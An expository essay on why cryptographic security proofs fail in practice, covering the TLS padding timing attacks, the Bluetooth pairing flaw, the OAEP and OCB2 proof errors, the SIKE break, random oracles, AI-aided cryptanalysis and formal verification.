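A stronger adversary can get messages of its choice encrypted. In May 1942, American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese naval messages meant Midway. They had the base there report by unencrypted radio that it was short of fresh water, and soon afterwards they read a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. In effect, they had got the enemy to encrypt a message they chose, which cryptographers call a chosen-plaintext attack. In the corresponding game, the adversary may submit as many messages as it likes and see their encryptions under the secret key, both before and after it receives the ciphertext it must identify.

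The stream cipher loses this game if it encrypts every message with the same G(k), because the adversary can ask for an encryption of m₀ and check whether it matches the challenge. Any cipher that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext fails in the same way. Encryption therefore has to mix in something new each time, such as a random number or a counter, as Goldwasser and Micali's system already did.

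The third adversary can also have ciphertexts decrypted. This is realistic because many computers decrypt whatever strangers send them and then react to the result. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that some web servers returned an error whenever a decrypted message had the wrong format, and that enough of these errors revealed a secret. In the chosen-ciphertext game, the adversary may ask for the decryption of anything except the challenge itself. For example, the key 0110 turned the message 1011 into the challenge 1101. An adversary that flips the last bit of the challenge and asks for the decryption of 1100 gets back 1010, and flipping the last bit of that gives the original message. To win this game, a system has to reject altered ciphertexts.

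A proof for the third adversary also covers the first two, since an adversary need not use all its powers. But the definitions still had gaps. In the standard games, the adversary submits a whole message and then sees the whole ciphertext. Koblitz and Menezes describe work by Joux, Martinet and Valette, who noticed that a smart card may accept a message one block at a time and return each encrypted block immediately, so an attacker can choose each block after seeing the previous one encrypted. Some schemes proven secure in the standard games are insecure against this attacker. As late as 2009, other researchers found discrepancies in the definition of chosen-ciphertext security, which everyone had thought was settled.

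### Two proofs for web encryption

TLS, originally called SSL, is the protocol that protects most web traffic. It has to keep messages secret and detect changes to them. To detect changes, the sender computes a message authentication code, a short tag that depends on the message and a secret key, and the receiver recomputes it. The versions of TLS discussed here attached the tag to the message and then encrypted both together.

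Krawczyk (2001), in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, showed that this order is not safe in general. He constructed a cipher that has Shannon's perfect secrecy but lets an active attacker discover passwords when it is combined with any tag in the TLS order. Encrypting first, then computing the tag from the ciphertext, is secure with any good cipher and any good tag. Krawczyk also proved that the TLS order is secure with the two kinds of cipher that TLS used, stream ciphers and a method called CBC, and concluded that practical implementations using them were "safe". He warned that this result was fragile, because small and seemingly harmless changes to the encryption could make it insecure.

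CBC works on blocks of fixed size, so TLS fills the last block with padding. Krawczyk's proof left the padding out. Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton later noted in *Tag Size Does Matter* that the proof covers a variant in which every message fills its blocks exactly, which "does not arise in TLS". A real receiver checks the padding, then the tag, and rejects the message if either is wrong. An attacker who can tell which check failed learns something about the message's contents.

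In September 2001, Moeller warned the TLS working group in *TLS insecurity (attack on CBC)* that the standard defined separate error messages for bad padding and a bad tag. TLS encrypts its error messages, which seemed to limit the damage, and implementers switched to a single message for both failures. But a server that found bad padding skipped the tag check, so it replied sooner. In 2003, Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues measured average reply times of 21.6 milliseconds for bad padding and 23.6 milliseconds for a bad tag in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel*. They could use this difference to recover an email password in less than an hour if they were close enough to the server on the network.

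Timing, power consumption, radiation and error messages can all leak information in this way, and are called side channels. Krawczyk's model had no clock, so it could not have represented this attack even if it had included the padding. The attack came two years after the proof. The model also made the simplifying assumption that every packet gets a new random starting value. TLS 1.0 instead reused the last block of the previous ciphertext, and Duong and Rizzo exploited that in 2011.

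TLS 1.1, published in 2006, instructed receivers to check a message's tag even when the padding was wrong. This left a small timing difference, which according to the standard "is not believed to be large enough to be exploitable". In 2011 Paterson and two co-authors proved that this design, including its padding, is secure and hides a message's exact length. They stated that the proof holds only if the receiver reports every failure with the same content and timing.

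Two years later Paterson helped to show that real software did not meet this condition. In *Lucky Thirteen*, he and AlFardan measured the remaining timing difference, a few hundred cycles on a modern processor, and used it to recover encrypted text. Another team had noticed the same difference but dismissed it as too small to measure over a network. Every implementation that AlFardan and Paterson examined was vulnerable to their attacks, to variants of them, or in one case to older attacks. As they wrote, their attacks "do not contradict" the 2011 theorem, because it applies only to software that meets the condition.

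The new attack was much harder to carry out than the old one. In 2003 an attacker with a dictionary of likely passwords had an even chance of success after about 166 connections. The simplest version of the 2013 attack needed about eight million connections for one block of text, though malware in the victim's browser could reduce this to about 8,000 per character. AlFardan and Paterson did not think the attack was a significant danger to ordinary users in that form, but they worked with software makers on patches and advised everyone to eventually stop using CBC in TLS. TLS 1.3 dropped CBC in 2018.

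### Bluetooth and the missing coordinate

When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a secret key by exchanging public values over the air. An attacker sitting between them could substitute other values and share a key with each device. To detect this, both devices in numeric comparison mode compute a six-digit number from what they have sent and received, and the owner confirms that the two displays match. The standard was meant to limit such an attacker to at most one success in a million tries.

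*Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode* (Lindell, 2009) gives what its abstract calls "a rigorous proof" that Bluetooth's numeric comparison mode is secure, under suitable assumptions about its cryptographic functions. The public values are points on an elliptic curve, each with an x and a y coordinate. Lindell's proof treats each point as a single abstract object and uses the whole object to calculate the six digits, but real Bluetooth uses only the x coordinate.

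The digits therefore match even if somebody has tampered with y. In 2018, Biham and Neumann showed in *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing* that this was enough to break the pairing. Against two vulnerable devices, they obtained the key in half the attempts, and the pairing failed in the other half. Koblitz and Menezes point out that in the version Lindell analysed, the six digits would have exposed the tampering with probability 0.999999.

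A simple check that the points lie on the agreed curve would have prevented the attack, because the altered points do not. The Bluetooth standard listed this check only as one of three optional ways to stop an older attack. Most manufacturers had chosen another of the three, changing their keys from time to time, and none of the implementations that Biham and Neumann tested included the check. After the disclosure, manufacturers patched their products and the standard changed.

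Lindell's model also covered only numeric comparison, which is one of several pairing modes that exist because some devices have no display and others no keyboard. In *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite*, Fischlin and Sanina observe that most proofs cover a single mode, while many recent attacks exploit the way the modes interact. In one attack, the attacker pairs with the first device in one mode and with the second in another. Both modes use six-digit numbers, so the owner cannot tell them apart and approves both connections. Fischlin and Sanina conclude that the full set of modes is not secure in the usual sense. They do prove that an attacker who was absent when two devices first paired cannot break into their later connections, provided the devices have the older and weaker options switched off.

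### A signature that belongs to two people

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Goldwasser, Micali and Ronald Rivest defined its security in 1984, and their definition is still standard. In it, the adversary may obtain the victim's signatures on any messages it likes, and wins if it produces a valid signature under the victim's key on a message the victim never signed.

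The 1984 definition covers forgery as people knew it from paper, but not an attacker who takes a signature the victim made and creates a new key pair under which it is also valid. With ink signatures, nobody had a reason to claim someone else's as their own. Koblitz and Menezes give the example of an online lottery in which players sign the numbers they choose. Alice's number wins, but before she collects, Bob creates a key pair under which her signature is also valid and takes the prize. Some, but not all, signature schemes that meet the 1984 definition allow this. One version of RSA is vulnerable if each user picks a random exponent but not if everyone shares a fixed one, although most people would expect the randomness to help.

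The omission came close to causing serious harm 31 years after the definition. Let's Encrypt is an organisation that issues certificates, which browsers use to check that a key belongs to a given website. In August 2015, a few months before its service opened, *Signature misuse vulnerability in draft-barnes-acme-04* (Ayer, 2015) reported that its draft protocol relied on a signature belonging to only one key. An attacker could have obtained a valid certificate for somebody else's website and then intercepted its traffic. The designers changed the protocol so that the evidence a website owner publishes identifies the owner's key. Ayer's later account, *Duplicate Signature Key Selection Attack in Let's Encrypt* (2015), attributes the flaw to the designers assuming more than signatures guarantee. That seems fair, since the 1984 definition never included this property. But people who use signatures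 rarely read the definition, and they would naturally take the property for granted.

### Wi-Fi and the key that came back

A phone that joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2 first exchanges four messages with the access point. This handshake confirms that both sides know the network's secret and gives them a new key for the session. In 2005 Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford proved that the key stays secret and that each side is really dealing with the other. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could still read traffic on most devices that used WPA2.

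The proof covered how the devices agree on a key, but not how a device installs the key and starts to encrypt with it. Radio messages often get lost, so the standard allows the access point to repeat part of the handshake. A phone that received the repeated message would install the same key again and reset the counter that made each packet's encryption different. It would then encrypt new packets with the same pads as earlier ones, the same mistake the Soviet pad makers had made. The attacker never learned the session key, so the Stanford group's result remained true.

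Software updates stopped devices from reinstalling a key already in use, so the protocol did not need to be replaced. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues published a model of WPA2 that includes key installation and the counters, and proved that the patched version is secure in that model.

### Why the theorem survives the attack

An attack can break a system without contradicting its security proof if it uses something the model leaves out. The proof's reduction is meant to turn a successful adversary into a solver for a hard problem, but to do so it has to supply everything the adversary would see in a real attack. For the stream cipher, that was only a ciphertext. Suppose instead that an adversary A works by timing a server's replies. The reduction has no server, and the model doesn't specify how long a reply should take, so inside the reduction A has nothing to measure and does no better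 than guessing. A can therefore steal passwords on a real network without helping anyone solve the hard problem.

The same thing happens when an ordinary attacker faces a system that differs from its model. An adversary that tampers with the y coordinate wins against real Bluetooth devices but loses against Lindell's version, where the digits reveal the tampering. In the signature and spending cap examples, the model differs from reality only in what counts as winning.

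*Security proofs prove non-failproof*, Jon's post to a cryptography mailing list, compares a security proof to a proof that a lock in a glass door can't be picked. Someone looking through the glass may see enough to have the right key made. The proof is still correct, and an unpickable lock is worth having, but the proof doesn't cover what the glass door lets an attacker see.

### Can a model include everything?

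The usual response to an attack of this kind is to add the missing power to the model and prove the repaired system secure again. *Provable security of Internet protocols* (Stebila, 2018) lists a series of increasingly complex definitions just for encryption with tags, beginning in 2000, each meant to capture more of what real attackers do. Koblitz and Menezes see the history of TLS as a cycle in which somebody proves a model secure, an attack exploits a detail the model left out, and designers change both the protocol and the model. The cycle still made progress. Krawczyk's paper stated no condition about padding or timing, but the 2011 proof named the condition that failed in 2013, so AlFardan and Paterson could identify exactly which assumption the software had broken.

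Some cryptographers have tried to cover whole categories of omission at once. Ran Canetti's universal composability, published in 2001, deals with systems that run beside other systems. The analyst describes an ideal version of the task, carried out by a party that everyone trusts. If two devices need to agree on a key, for example, the trusted party gives both the same random key and tells the attacker only that they now have one. The definition also includes an environment, a procedure that represents everything else running alongside the protocol. It gives the participants their inputs, receives their outputs, and communicates with the attacker throughout. The protocol is secure if, for every attacker on the real protocol, there is an attacker on the ideal version such that no efficient environment can distinguish the real protocol with its attacker from the ideal version with its attacker.

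Because the environment can be any efficient procedure, it can include other protocols and other copies of the same one. Canetti proved that a protocol that meets this definition can replace the trusted party in any larger system without making that system less secure. Designers can therefore prove each part secure once and then combine the parts. Security in an ordinary security game does not guarantee this, as the Bluetooth modes show.

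Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved in the same year that two parties alone cannot meet this definition even for a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. They need outside help, such as a random string that both trust. The basic theorem also assumes that the parts do not share secrets, but real products often use one key for several purposes. And the environment observes only what the model includes. If replies take no time in the model, a protocol can be universally composable and still leak a password through its timing.

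Leakage-resilient cryptography addresses side channels by letting the adversary in the model learn anything about the secret key, up to a limit on the number of bits. The model therefore doesn't need to list specific channels such as timing, power and radiation. A theorem might then guarantee that a scheme stays secure even if half the bits of the key leak, including through side channels that nobody has discovered yet.

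Koblitz and Menezes call this model "woefully inadequate" because nobody can guarantee the limit on leakage. How much a device leaks depends on its physical construction, its software and how close the attacker can get, and the theorem doesn't address any of these. They add that leakage-resilient schemes are usually slower and more complicated, which gives attackers more places to look and makes practical countermeasures harder to add. They think it is hopeless to seek a formal model of all side channels, and that engineers have to deal with them case by case.

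One can reply that most ciphers already rest on hardness assumptions, and a stated limit at least gives engineers something to measure. Some schemes also replace the key regularly, so the limit applies to each period between replacements rather than to the device's whole lifetime.

This reply does not fully answer the objection, because a limit on leakage has to hold separately for every model of chip, wherever the chip is kept, whereas a hardness assumption, if true, holds for every device.

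### Checks that the proof does not need

Even if no model includes everything, designers can add some protection against what theirs omits. Koblitz and Menezes call a feature a safety margin if nobody knows it to be necessary but it might help against an attack outside the model. For example, the signature standards could have required signers to include their public key in the message and receivers to check for it. The 1984 definition gives no reason to do this, but it would have taken little extra work and defeated the standard way of claiming another person's signature. Similarly, checking that a received point lies on the right curve would have protected Bluetooth. Computing the tag after encryption would have prevented TLS's problems with padding, because a receiver can then reject an altered message before decrypting it.

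Adding a defence does not always make a system safer. A common defence against timing attacks inserts dummy steps so that a device does the same amount of work whether a bit of the key is 0 or 1. But an attacker who can make the device malfunction at a chosen moment may be able to identify the dummy steps, because an error in one does not change the result. The best margins are probably simple checks on external inputs, because they add little for an attacker to exploit.

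Designers may even remove such a check because of a proof. MQV, an older protocol for agreeing on keys, required each side to verify the other's public key, because its designers knew of an attack that this prevented. Krawczyk left the verification out of HMQV, a faster variant with a security proof, because the proof did not seem to require it. Koblitz and Menezes report that the proof had flaws, and that some versions of HMQV were vulnerable to the same attack that the check had prevented.

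## What if the assumption or the proof is wrong?

The attacks on Wi-Fi and web encryption exploited things the security models left out, so the theorems remained true. A guarantee can also fail because the proof or the hardness assumption is wrong. A mistake in the proof may mean there is no theorem, and even a correct theorem guarantees nothing about the system if the assumption is false. Both problems have been found in important systems, sometimes many years after experts had accepted the result.

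### Errors that lasted for years

Koblitz and Menezes list ten major security proofs in which other researchers later found errors. All ten concern systems of practical importance, and by their count seven come from Crypto and Eurocrypt, two of the field's most prestigious conferences. Going by publication dates, the errors lasted between two and eleven years, and six lasted at least seven. In the same survey, they also list faulty proofs for about 35 other kinds of system.

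Koblitz and Menezes blame working conditions. Conferences have strict deadlines, so authors write and reviewers read in a hurry. The security proof usually goes into an appendix, which reviewers don't have to read, and checking other people's proofs brings little recognition. The number of papers posted to the field's main online archive has also grown, from fewer than four a week in 2002 to 24 a week by 2018. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, who did much to bring security proofs into practical cryptography, wrote that many proofs had become "essentially unverifiable".

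The list shows that an error in a well-known proof by leading researchers can go unnoticed for a decade. It does not show how common such errors are, because nobody knows how many comparable proofs are sound.

### A gap in the proof of OAEP

Bellare and Rogaway introduced OAEP in 1994. It scrambles a message with random padding before the sender applies a function such as RSA, which anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse. Their proof was supposed to show that OAEP is secure even against an adversary that can have other ciphertexts decrypted, assuming only that the function is hard to reverse. Cryptographers widely accepted the proof, and nobody noticed for seven years that it had a gap.

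The reduction has to answer decryption requests without the secret needed to compute the answers. The original argument did not establish that the reduction could always answer correctly. In *OAEP Reconsidered*, Shoup pointed out this gap and proved that no reduction of the usual kind, like the one for the stream cipher, could close it from the same assumption.

This did not mean that OAEP was insecure. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues (2004) proved its security under the stronger assumption that an attacker cannot recover even a certain part of the function's input. For RSA, this follows from the ordinary assumption that the function is hard to reverse, so OAEP with RSA regained its guarantee, though with a larger loss in the reduction. For other functions, the original claim still has no proof. People who used OAEP with RSA had relied for seven years on a theorem that nobody had proved,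 and they were lucky that it turned out to be nearly true.

### OCB2

The users of OCB2, a method for encrypting a message and protecting it against alteration in one efficient operation, were less lucky. Rogaway published OCB2 with a security proof in 2004, and the International Organization for Standardization included it in a standard in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) reports that people widely believed it to be secure because of its proofs.

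In October 2018, Inoue and Minematsu showed that an attacker who obtained the encryption of a single suitable message could forge a ciphertext that the receiver would accept although the sender had never sent it. They tested their attacks on reference code for OCB2. The secrecy of messages still seemed intact until November, when Iwata (2018), in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*, built on their work and a note by Bertram Poettering to show that an attacker who can have other ciphertexts decrypted could also recover messages.

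OCB2 contains a smaller component with its own security proof, which holds only if the surrounding system uses the component within certain technical restrictions. The proof was correct, but Inoue, Iwata and colleagues observed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (2019) that OCB2, which relied on it, does not always respect those restrictions.

The attacks do not work on OCB1 or OCB3, the other versions of the design. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein called the OCB2 story "terrifying", though he noted that Rogaway had been recommending OCB3 for years (Bernstein (2018)). The first forgery requires so little from the attacker that somebody could have found it at any time in those 14 years, but the proof may have discouraged people from looking.

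### From harmless to fatal

When someone finds an error in a security proof, Koblitz and Menezes see four possibilities:

1. Someone repairs the proof or finds another proof of the same result, perhaps after a small change to the system. This happened with EMAC, a method for computing authentication tags.
2. Someone proves a weaker result, with a stronger assumption or a greater loss in the reduction. OAEP is one case. Another is CBC-MAC, a relative of EMAC, which now has a correct proof with looser bounds.
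3. Nobody finds a satisfactory proof, but there is a convincing informal argument that the attacks in question will fail in practice.
4. A realistic attack shows that the claimed theorem is false. OCB2 is an example, and so is XLS, a method for encrypting messages of awkward lengths that turned out to be completely insecure.

They recommend assuming the worst until someone shows otherwise. This is sensible because when a gap is first found, nobody may know which of the four it is. They also object to colleagues who insist that proofs are essential but treat errors in them as unimportant.

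### When the hard problem is easy

Hardness assumptions have also failed. Koblitz and Menezes describe a series of problems that were much easier than their inventors thought. One encryption scheme used keys meant to give 128 bits of security, which should put an attack far beyond all the computers on Earth, but researchers recovered the keys in a few seconds. An attack on another scheme, meant to give at least 80 bits, took 5 minutes on one proposed set of parameters and 30 minutes on another.

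Many of these problems were new, each invented for one particular system. Koblitz and Menezes point out that other mathematicians have little reason to study such a problem. Solving it might not break the system, because the reduction works in only one direction. Someone who spends a year finding a fast solution may therefore only invalidate a proof, and the designers can reply with a new proof based on a slightly different problem. Goldwasser and Yael Kalai warned that the field could end up assuming "that the scheme itself is secure", in which case the proof would add nothing.

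The most prominent example is multilinear maps, which are methods for computing with hidden numbers. Anyone can add the numbers, multiply a limited number of them together and check whether the result is zero, but nobody is supposed to be able to read them. Garg, Gentry and Halevi proposed the first approximate construction in 2013. Other cryptographers soon used such maps to design systems that had seemed impossible, including ways to scramble a program so that it still runs but hides how it works. The security claims relied on new assumptions that few people had studied. Researchers proposed four variants of the main assumption, and others refuted all four. Their attacks also broke several of the program-scrambling schemes.

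Older assumptions can fail too. In a blind signature scheme, the signer does not see the message. In 2001 Claus Schnorr noted that one type of blind signature is secure against an attacker who opens many signing sessions at once only if a problem called ROS is hard. Twenty years later, Benhamouda and colleagues published an efficient way to solve ROS, which broke the scheme's security against such an attacker.

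SIKE had received much more public review. It was a candidate in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signatures that should withstand quantum computers. Its security depended on certain maps between elliptic curves, called isogenies, being hard to find. David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed the underlying method in 2011, and SIKE entered the competition in 2017. NIST advanced it to the fourth round in July 2022. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the key of the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core.

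The attack's main mathematical tool, a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, was older than SIKE itself. The attack also depended on extra information that SIKE's users had to publish, so it did not solve the general problem of finding isogenies. Koblitz and Menezes had already recorded two failures of newer variants of SIKE's assumption, in 2019 and 2021. In one of those cases they correctly described the original assumption as "better-studied", but a decade of study had not revealed its weakness.

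### Algorithms that exist but that nobody can find

Sometimes an assumption covers more than the people who rely on it realize. HMAC is a popular method for computing authentication tags. In 2006 Bellare published a new proof for a close relative of HMAC. The proof assumes that nobody can tell a smaller function inside it, when used with a secret key, from a random function. To estimate the security this gave in practice, Bellare used the best known attack on the smaller function, which was to guess the key. With the hash function SHA-1 and messages of up to about a million blocks, the theorem then seemed to guarantee security for up to 2⁶⁰ queries.

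Koblitz and Menezes found a flaw in this interpretation in 2012. The reduction uses a pair of messages that maximizes a certain probability. Such a pair exists, but finding it is infeasible. The reduction therefore turns a successful attacker into an algorithm that exists mathematically but that nobody could write down. Ruling out the attacker requires assuming that even algorithms of this kind fail against the smaller function, but some of them do far better than guessing the key. Repeating Bellare's calculation with one of these gives a guarantee for at most 2³⁰ queries, about a billion instead of a billion billion.

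Nobody had broken HMAC, and Bellare replied that specialists already understood that proofs with concrete numbers cover algorithms that exist but that nobody could find. Many theorists prefer to include these algorithms because the theorem then rules out more attackers. But Koblitz and Menezes point out that including them also makes the assumption stronger. People's long failure to find a fast algorithm is some evidence that no findable one exists, but it is very little evidence about algorithms that nobody could find.

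### Pretending that a hash function is random

Many proofs also idealize part of the system, as the original proof for Full Domain Hash did with its hash function. A real hash function only looks random, and proofs about it are difficult, so Bellare and Rogaway proposed replacing it in the proof with a random oracle, an imaginary box that everyone can consult. The box returns a fresh random string for each new input, and the same string whenever that input is repeated. The proof for OAEP also uses a random oracle.

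The random oracle gives the reduction two advantages. An attacker can compute a real hash privately on its own machine, but in the model it has to send every question to the box, and the reduction stands in for the box. The reduction therefore receives each question and can choose the answers, as long as they look random. Without these advantages, cryptographers often have no proof for the same system.

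A real hash function is a short program that anyone can read, so it is not a random oracle. Bernstein has suggested thinking of models like the random oracle model as a stipulation that the attack will not exploit any features of the idealized part. The guarantee therefore covers only strategies that use nothing about the hash function except its inputs and outputs.

Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi proved in 1998 that this restriction can matter, by constructing systems that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Roughly speaking, such a system is deliberately designed to reveal its secret to anyone who presents a short program that predicts the hash's answers. Anyone can do this for a real hash function because its code is public, but no such program exists for a random oracle.

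Koblitz and Menezes do not think this is a reason to avoid random oracles. They argue that after more than two decades of effort, the only failures were contrived systems that violate obvious principles of cryptography. Avoiding random oracles can also do harm. By the end of 2018, about 300 articles had "without random oracles" in their titles, and some of the replacements were more complicated and easier to attack in ways the model left out. For example, one variant of RSA signatures without a random oracle lets an attacker claim someone else's signature, which ordinary RSA with a fixed exponent prevents. Other replacements rely on assumptions stranger than the random oracle itself.

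The claim that only contrived systems fail became harder to defend in 2025, when Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published *How to Prove False Statements*. The paper studies a method by which one computer proves to another that it has carried out a long calculation correctly. In the original version, the checker sends the prover random challenges. In practice, the prover usually computes the challenges itself with a hash function, which removes the need for interaction and is secure if the hash is a random oracle. The paper shows that for a standard protocol of this kind, whatever hash function it uses, an attacker can construct a program and a convincing proof of a false statement about that program's output.

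The program is still contrived, but the protocol was widely studied and used in practice. The result does not break OAEP or ordinary signatures. It matters most where a dishonest participant can choose the program, because the checker may then accept a false result.

### Weaknesses found while testing AI models

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were not publishing their methods.

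Three days earlier, ONCD, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, three US agencies that work on cybersecurity, had said in a joint notice that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to post-quantum encryption faster. In its guidance, the agency told them to remove several older methods but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened those methods, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

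In a separate result published on November 30, Anthropic used AI to find a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Most of NIST's post-quantum standards rest on problems about structured lattices. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, explains that the attack would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use, and that it does not improve attacks by ordinary computers. Anthropic said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. NIST (2026) remained confident in its standards but called for a re-evaluation of its projections because AI was providing ever more capable tools for analysis.

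### What decades of failed attempts are worth

The security proofs already cover any procedure within their limits, so they do not need rewriting for AI attackers. However, the reason for believing the assumption has changed.

That reason was mostly a long record of failed attempts, which has the same weakness as the 3,000 random tests of a safety constraint. Decades of human failure are good evidence that a mathematician with the usual training will not solve the problem next year, but weaker evidence about a system that searches differently or can try many more ideas. Two people broke SIKE by connecting it with a theorem from 1997. An AI system that knows most of the published literature could look for connections like that across all of mathematics.

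People's failure to solve a problem is still some evidence that it is hard, because problems that are hard for people are often hard for other searchers too. The announcements in December also concerned only some of the cryptography in use. Goldwasser sees the new AI tools as a chance to discover fundamental limits on what it takes to break a system. If powerful AI systems work on a problem for several years without solving it, there will be better grounds than there are now for trusting that it is hard. This requires the people who run such searches to report their failures as well as their successes. Whether the problem is hard will also need to be asked again with each more capable model.

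In the meantime, designers can avoid depending on a single assumption. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on web traffic in 2019, they combined it with an older method so that an attacker would have had to break both. The 2022 attack alone would therefore not have been enough to read that traffic. Designers can also make algorithms easy to replace. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, considers this agility a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. But replacing an algorithm does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. The National Security Agency warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later.

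### Are security proofs worth having?

Defenders of provable security say that rigorous proofs turned cryptography "from an art to a science". Koblitz and Menezes attribute this view to Goldreich and to the textbook authors Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell, for whom anything less than a proof is merely heuristic. Katz also called it "snobbery at its purest" to reject cryptographers' proofs because they fall short of the standards of pure mathematics, and Koblitz and Menezes quote this with approval. Both sides want designers to write proofs, but they disagree about how much confidence a proof should give.

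The ten faulty proofs are strong evidence against trusting a proof merely because a good conference published it, but not evidence that systems without proofs do better. Lindell, whose own proof missed the attack on Bluetooth, wrote that researchers had often found weaknesses in key exchange protocols that had no proof, sometimes many years after their release. A written proof also gives critics something to check, unlike an informal belief that a system is secure. Shoup could identify the faulty step for OAEP because Bellare and Rogaway had written their argument down, and the theorem about OCB2's component stated the restrictions that OCB2 violated.

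In her December essay, Goldwasser, who helped found the field, bases confidence in cryptography on systems' ability to withstand "rigorous scrutiny" and to evolve as new discoveries appear. The essay discloses that she is a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI also say that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. On its own, surviving those attempts is the same kind of evidence as a record of passed tests, but a proof narrows down what critics have to examine.

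Koblitz and Menezes seem right that a new proof deserves much less trust than the word "proof" suggests, though designers should probably still write one, as their opponents argue. After the gap in OAEP became known, Jacques Stern and three colleagues wrote that "proofs also need time to be validated through public discussion". The time needed depends on the proof. The reduction for the stream cipher fits on one page, and thousands of students have worked through it. A forty-page proof in the appendix of a new conference paper may have had no careful reader except its authors.

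## Does checking the proof by computer close the gap?

A computer can check every step of a forty-page proof, which human readers rarely do, so an error in reasoning like the one that went unnoticed in OAEP for seven years is very unlikely to get through. Formal verification is a computer-checked proof that a program or design meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the system must or must not do. Verified programs have still failed. In some cases the specification was wrong or the machine did not behave as the proof assumed, and in many others the fault was in code the proof did not cover.

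### The spending cap on a real processor

The proof for the spending cap treated T as an ordinary number. Suppose a programmer writes the ledger for a small processor that stores every number in eight bits, which can hold only 0 to 255. Larger numbers wrap around, so 256 becomes 0 and 257 becomes 1. If T is 90 and a request for 200 arrives, the sum should be 290, but the processor gets 290 − 256 = 34. Since 34 is below 100, the ledger pays and sets T to 34. The agent has now spent 290 units, although T never exceeded 100.

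To verify the program, somebody first has to write a specification. "T never exceeds 100" is inadequate because the faulty ledger satisfies it. A better specification is "P never exceeds 100", where P is the true sum of all payments. P is an ordinary number that exists only in the proof.

The proof also needs a model of the machine, a formal description of what each instruction does. Here the model must include the rule that sums wrap around at 256. If it used ordinary arithmetic instead, the original induction would succeed, and the faulty ledger would count as verified.

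With the right model, the proof gets stuck. The induction needs T to equal P after every payment, and this fails as soon as T + a reaches 256. Attempted proofs often expose bugs in this way. The programmer can repair the ledger by checking whether a ≤ 100 − T instead of whether T + a ≤ 100. The proof is then:

1. Before any request, T and P are both 0.
2. Suppose T = P ≤ 100 and a request for a arrives. The processor computes 100 − T, which is between 0 and 100, so nothing wraps around.
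3. If a ≤ 100 − T, the ledger pays. The true sum is now P + a, which is at most 100 and fits in eight bits, so T still equals P.
4. If a is larger, the ledger rejects the request, and T and P stay the same.

Finally, the programmer writes this proof in a formal language and gives it to a checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are widely used systems with such a checker. The checker works the same way whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs is therefore one of the best uses for language models. If a model makes up a nonsensical step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

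### What the checker cannot check

A checker would probably have prevented both the OAEP and OCB2 mistakes. Bellare and Rogaway could not have finished the OAEP proof without showing that the reduction answers every decryption request correctly. Nobody could have applied the theorem about OCB2's component without proving that OCB2 respects the theorem's restrictions.

A proof's trusted base is everything it relies on without proof, including the hardware, the tools, any unproved code and the specification itself. The Ethereum Foundation listed part of this base for a proof about SP1, a system that lets one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. The proof relies on a published model of the RISC-V processor design and on tools that translate both that model and SP1's rules into Lean. It also relies on the wording of the theorems and any axioms they use.

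Even a good model of a processor can leave out something important. Proofs about programs normally assume that memory keeps what the program stores. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could flip bits in neighbouring rows, and they produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A verified program running on one of those modules could go wrong even if its proof had no errors.

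The checker is part of the trusted base too. It is short and many people have examined it, so it is probably the safest part, but it could still contain a bug. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider whether a language model might have exploited such a bug. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker reduces this risk.

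### seL4 and CompCert

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, an operating system core that controls what all other programs on a computer may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what their specification describes, for every input. They stated that the proof assumed the correctness of the hardware, the code that starts the system, a few hundred lines written directly in machine instructions, and the compiler, which translates C into such instructions. In 2013 some of the same researchers removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the compiled program matches the C code.

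CompCert, a C compiler, has a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes in verifying large programs.

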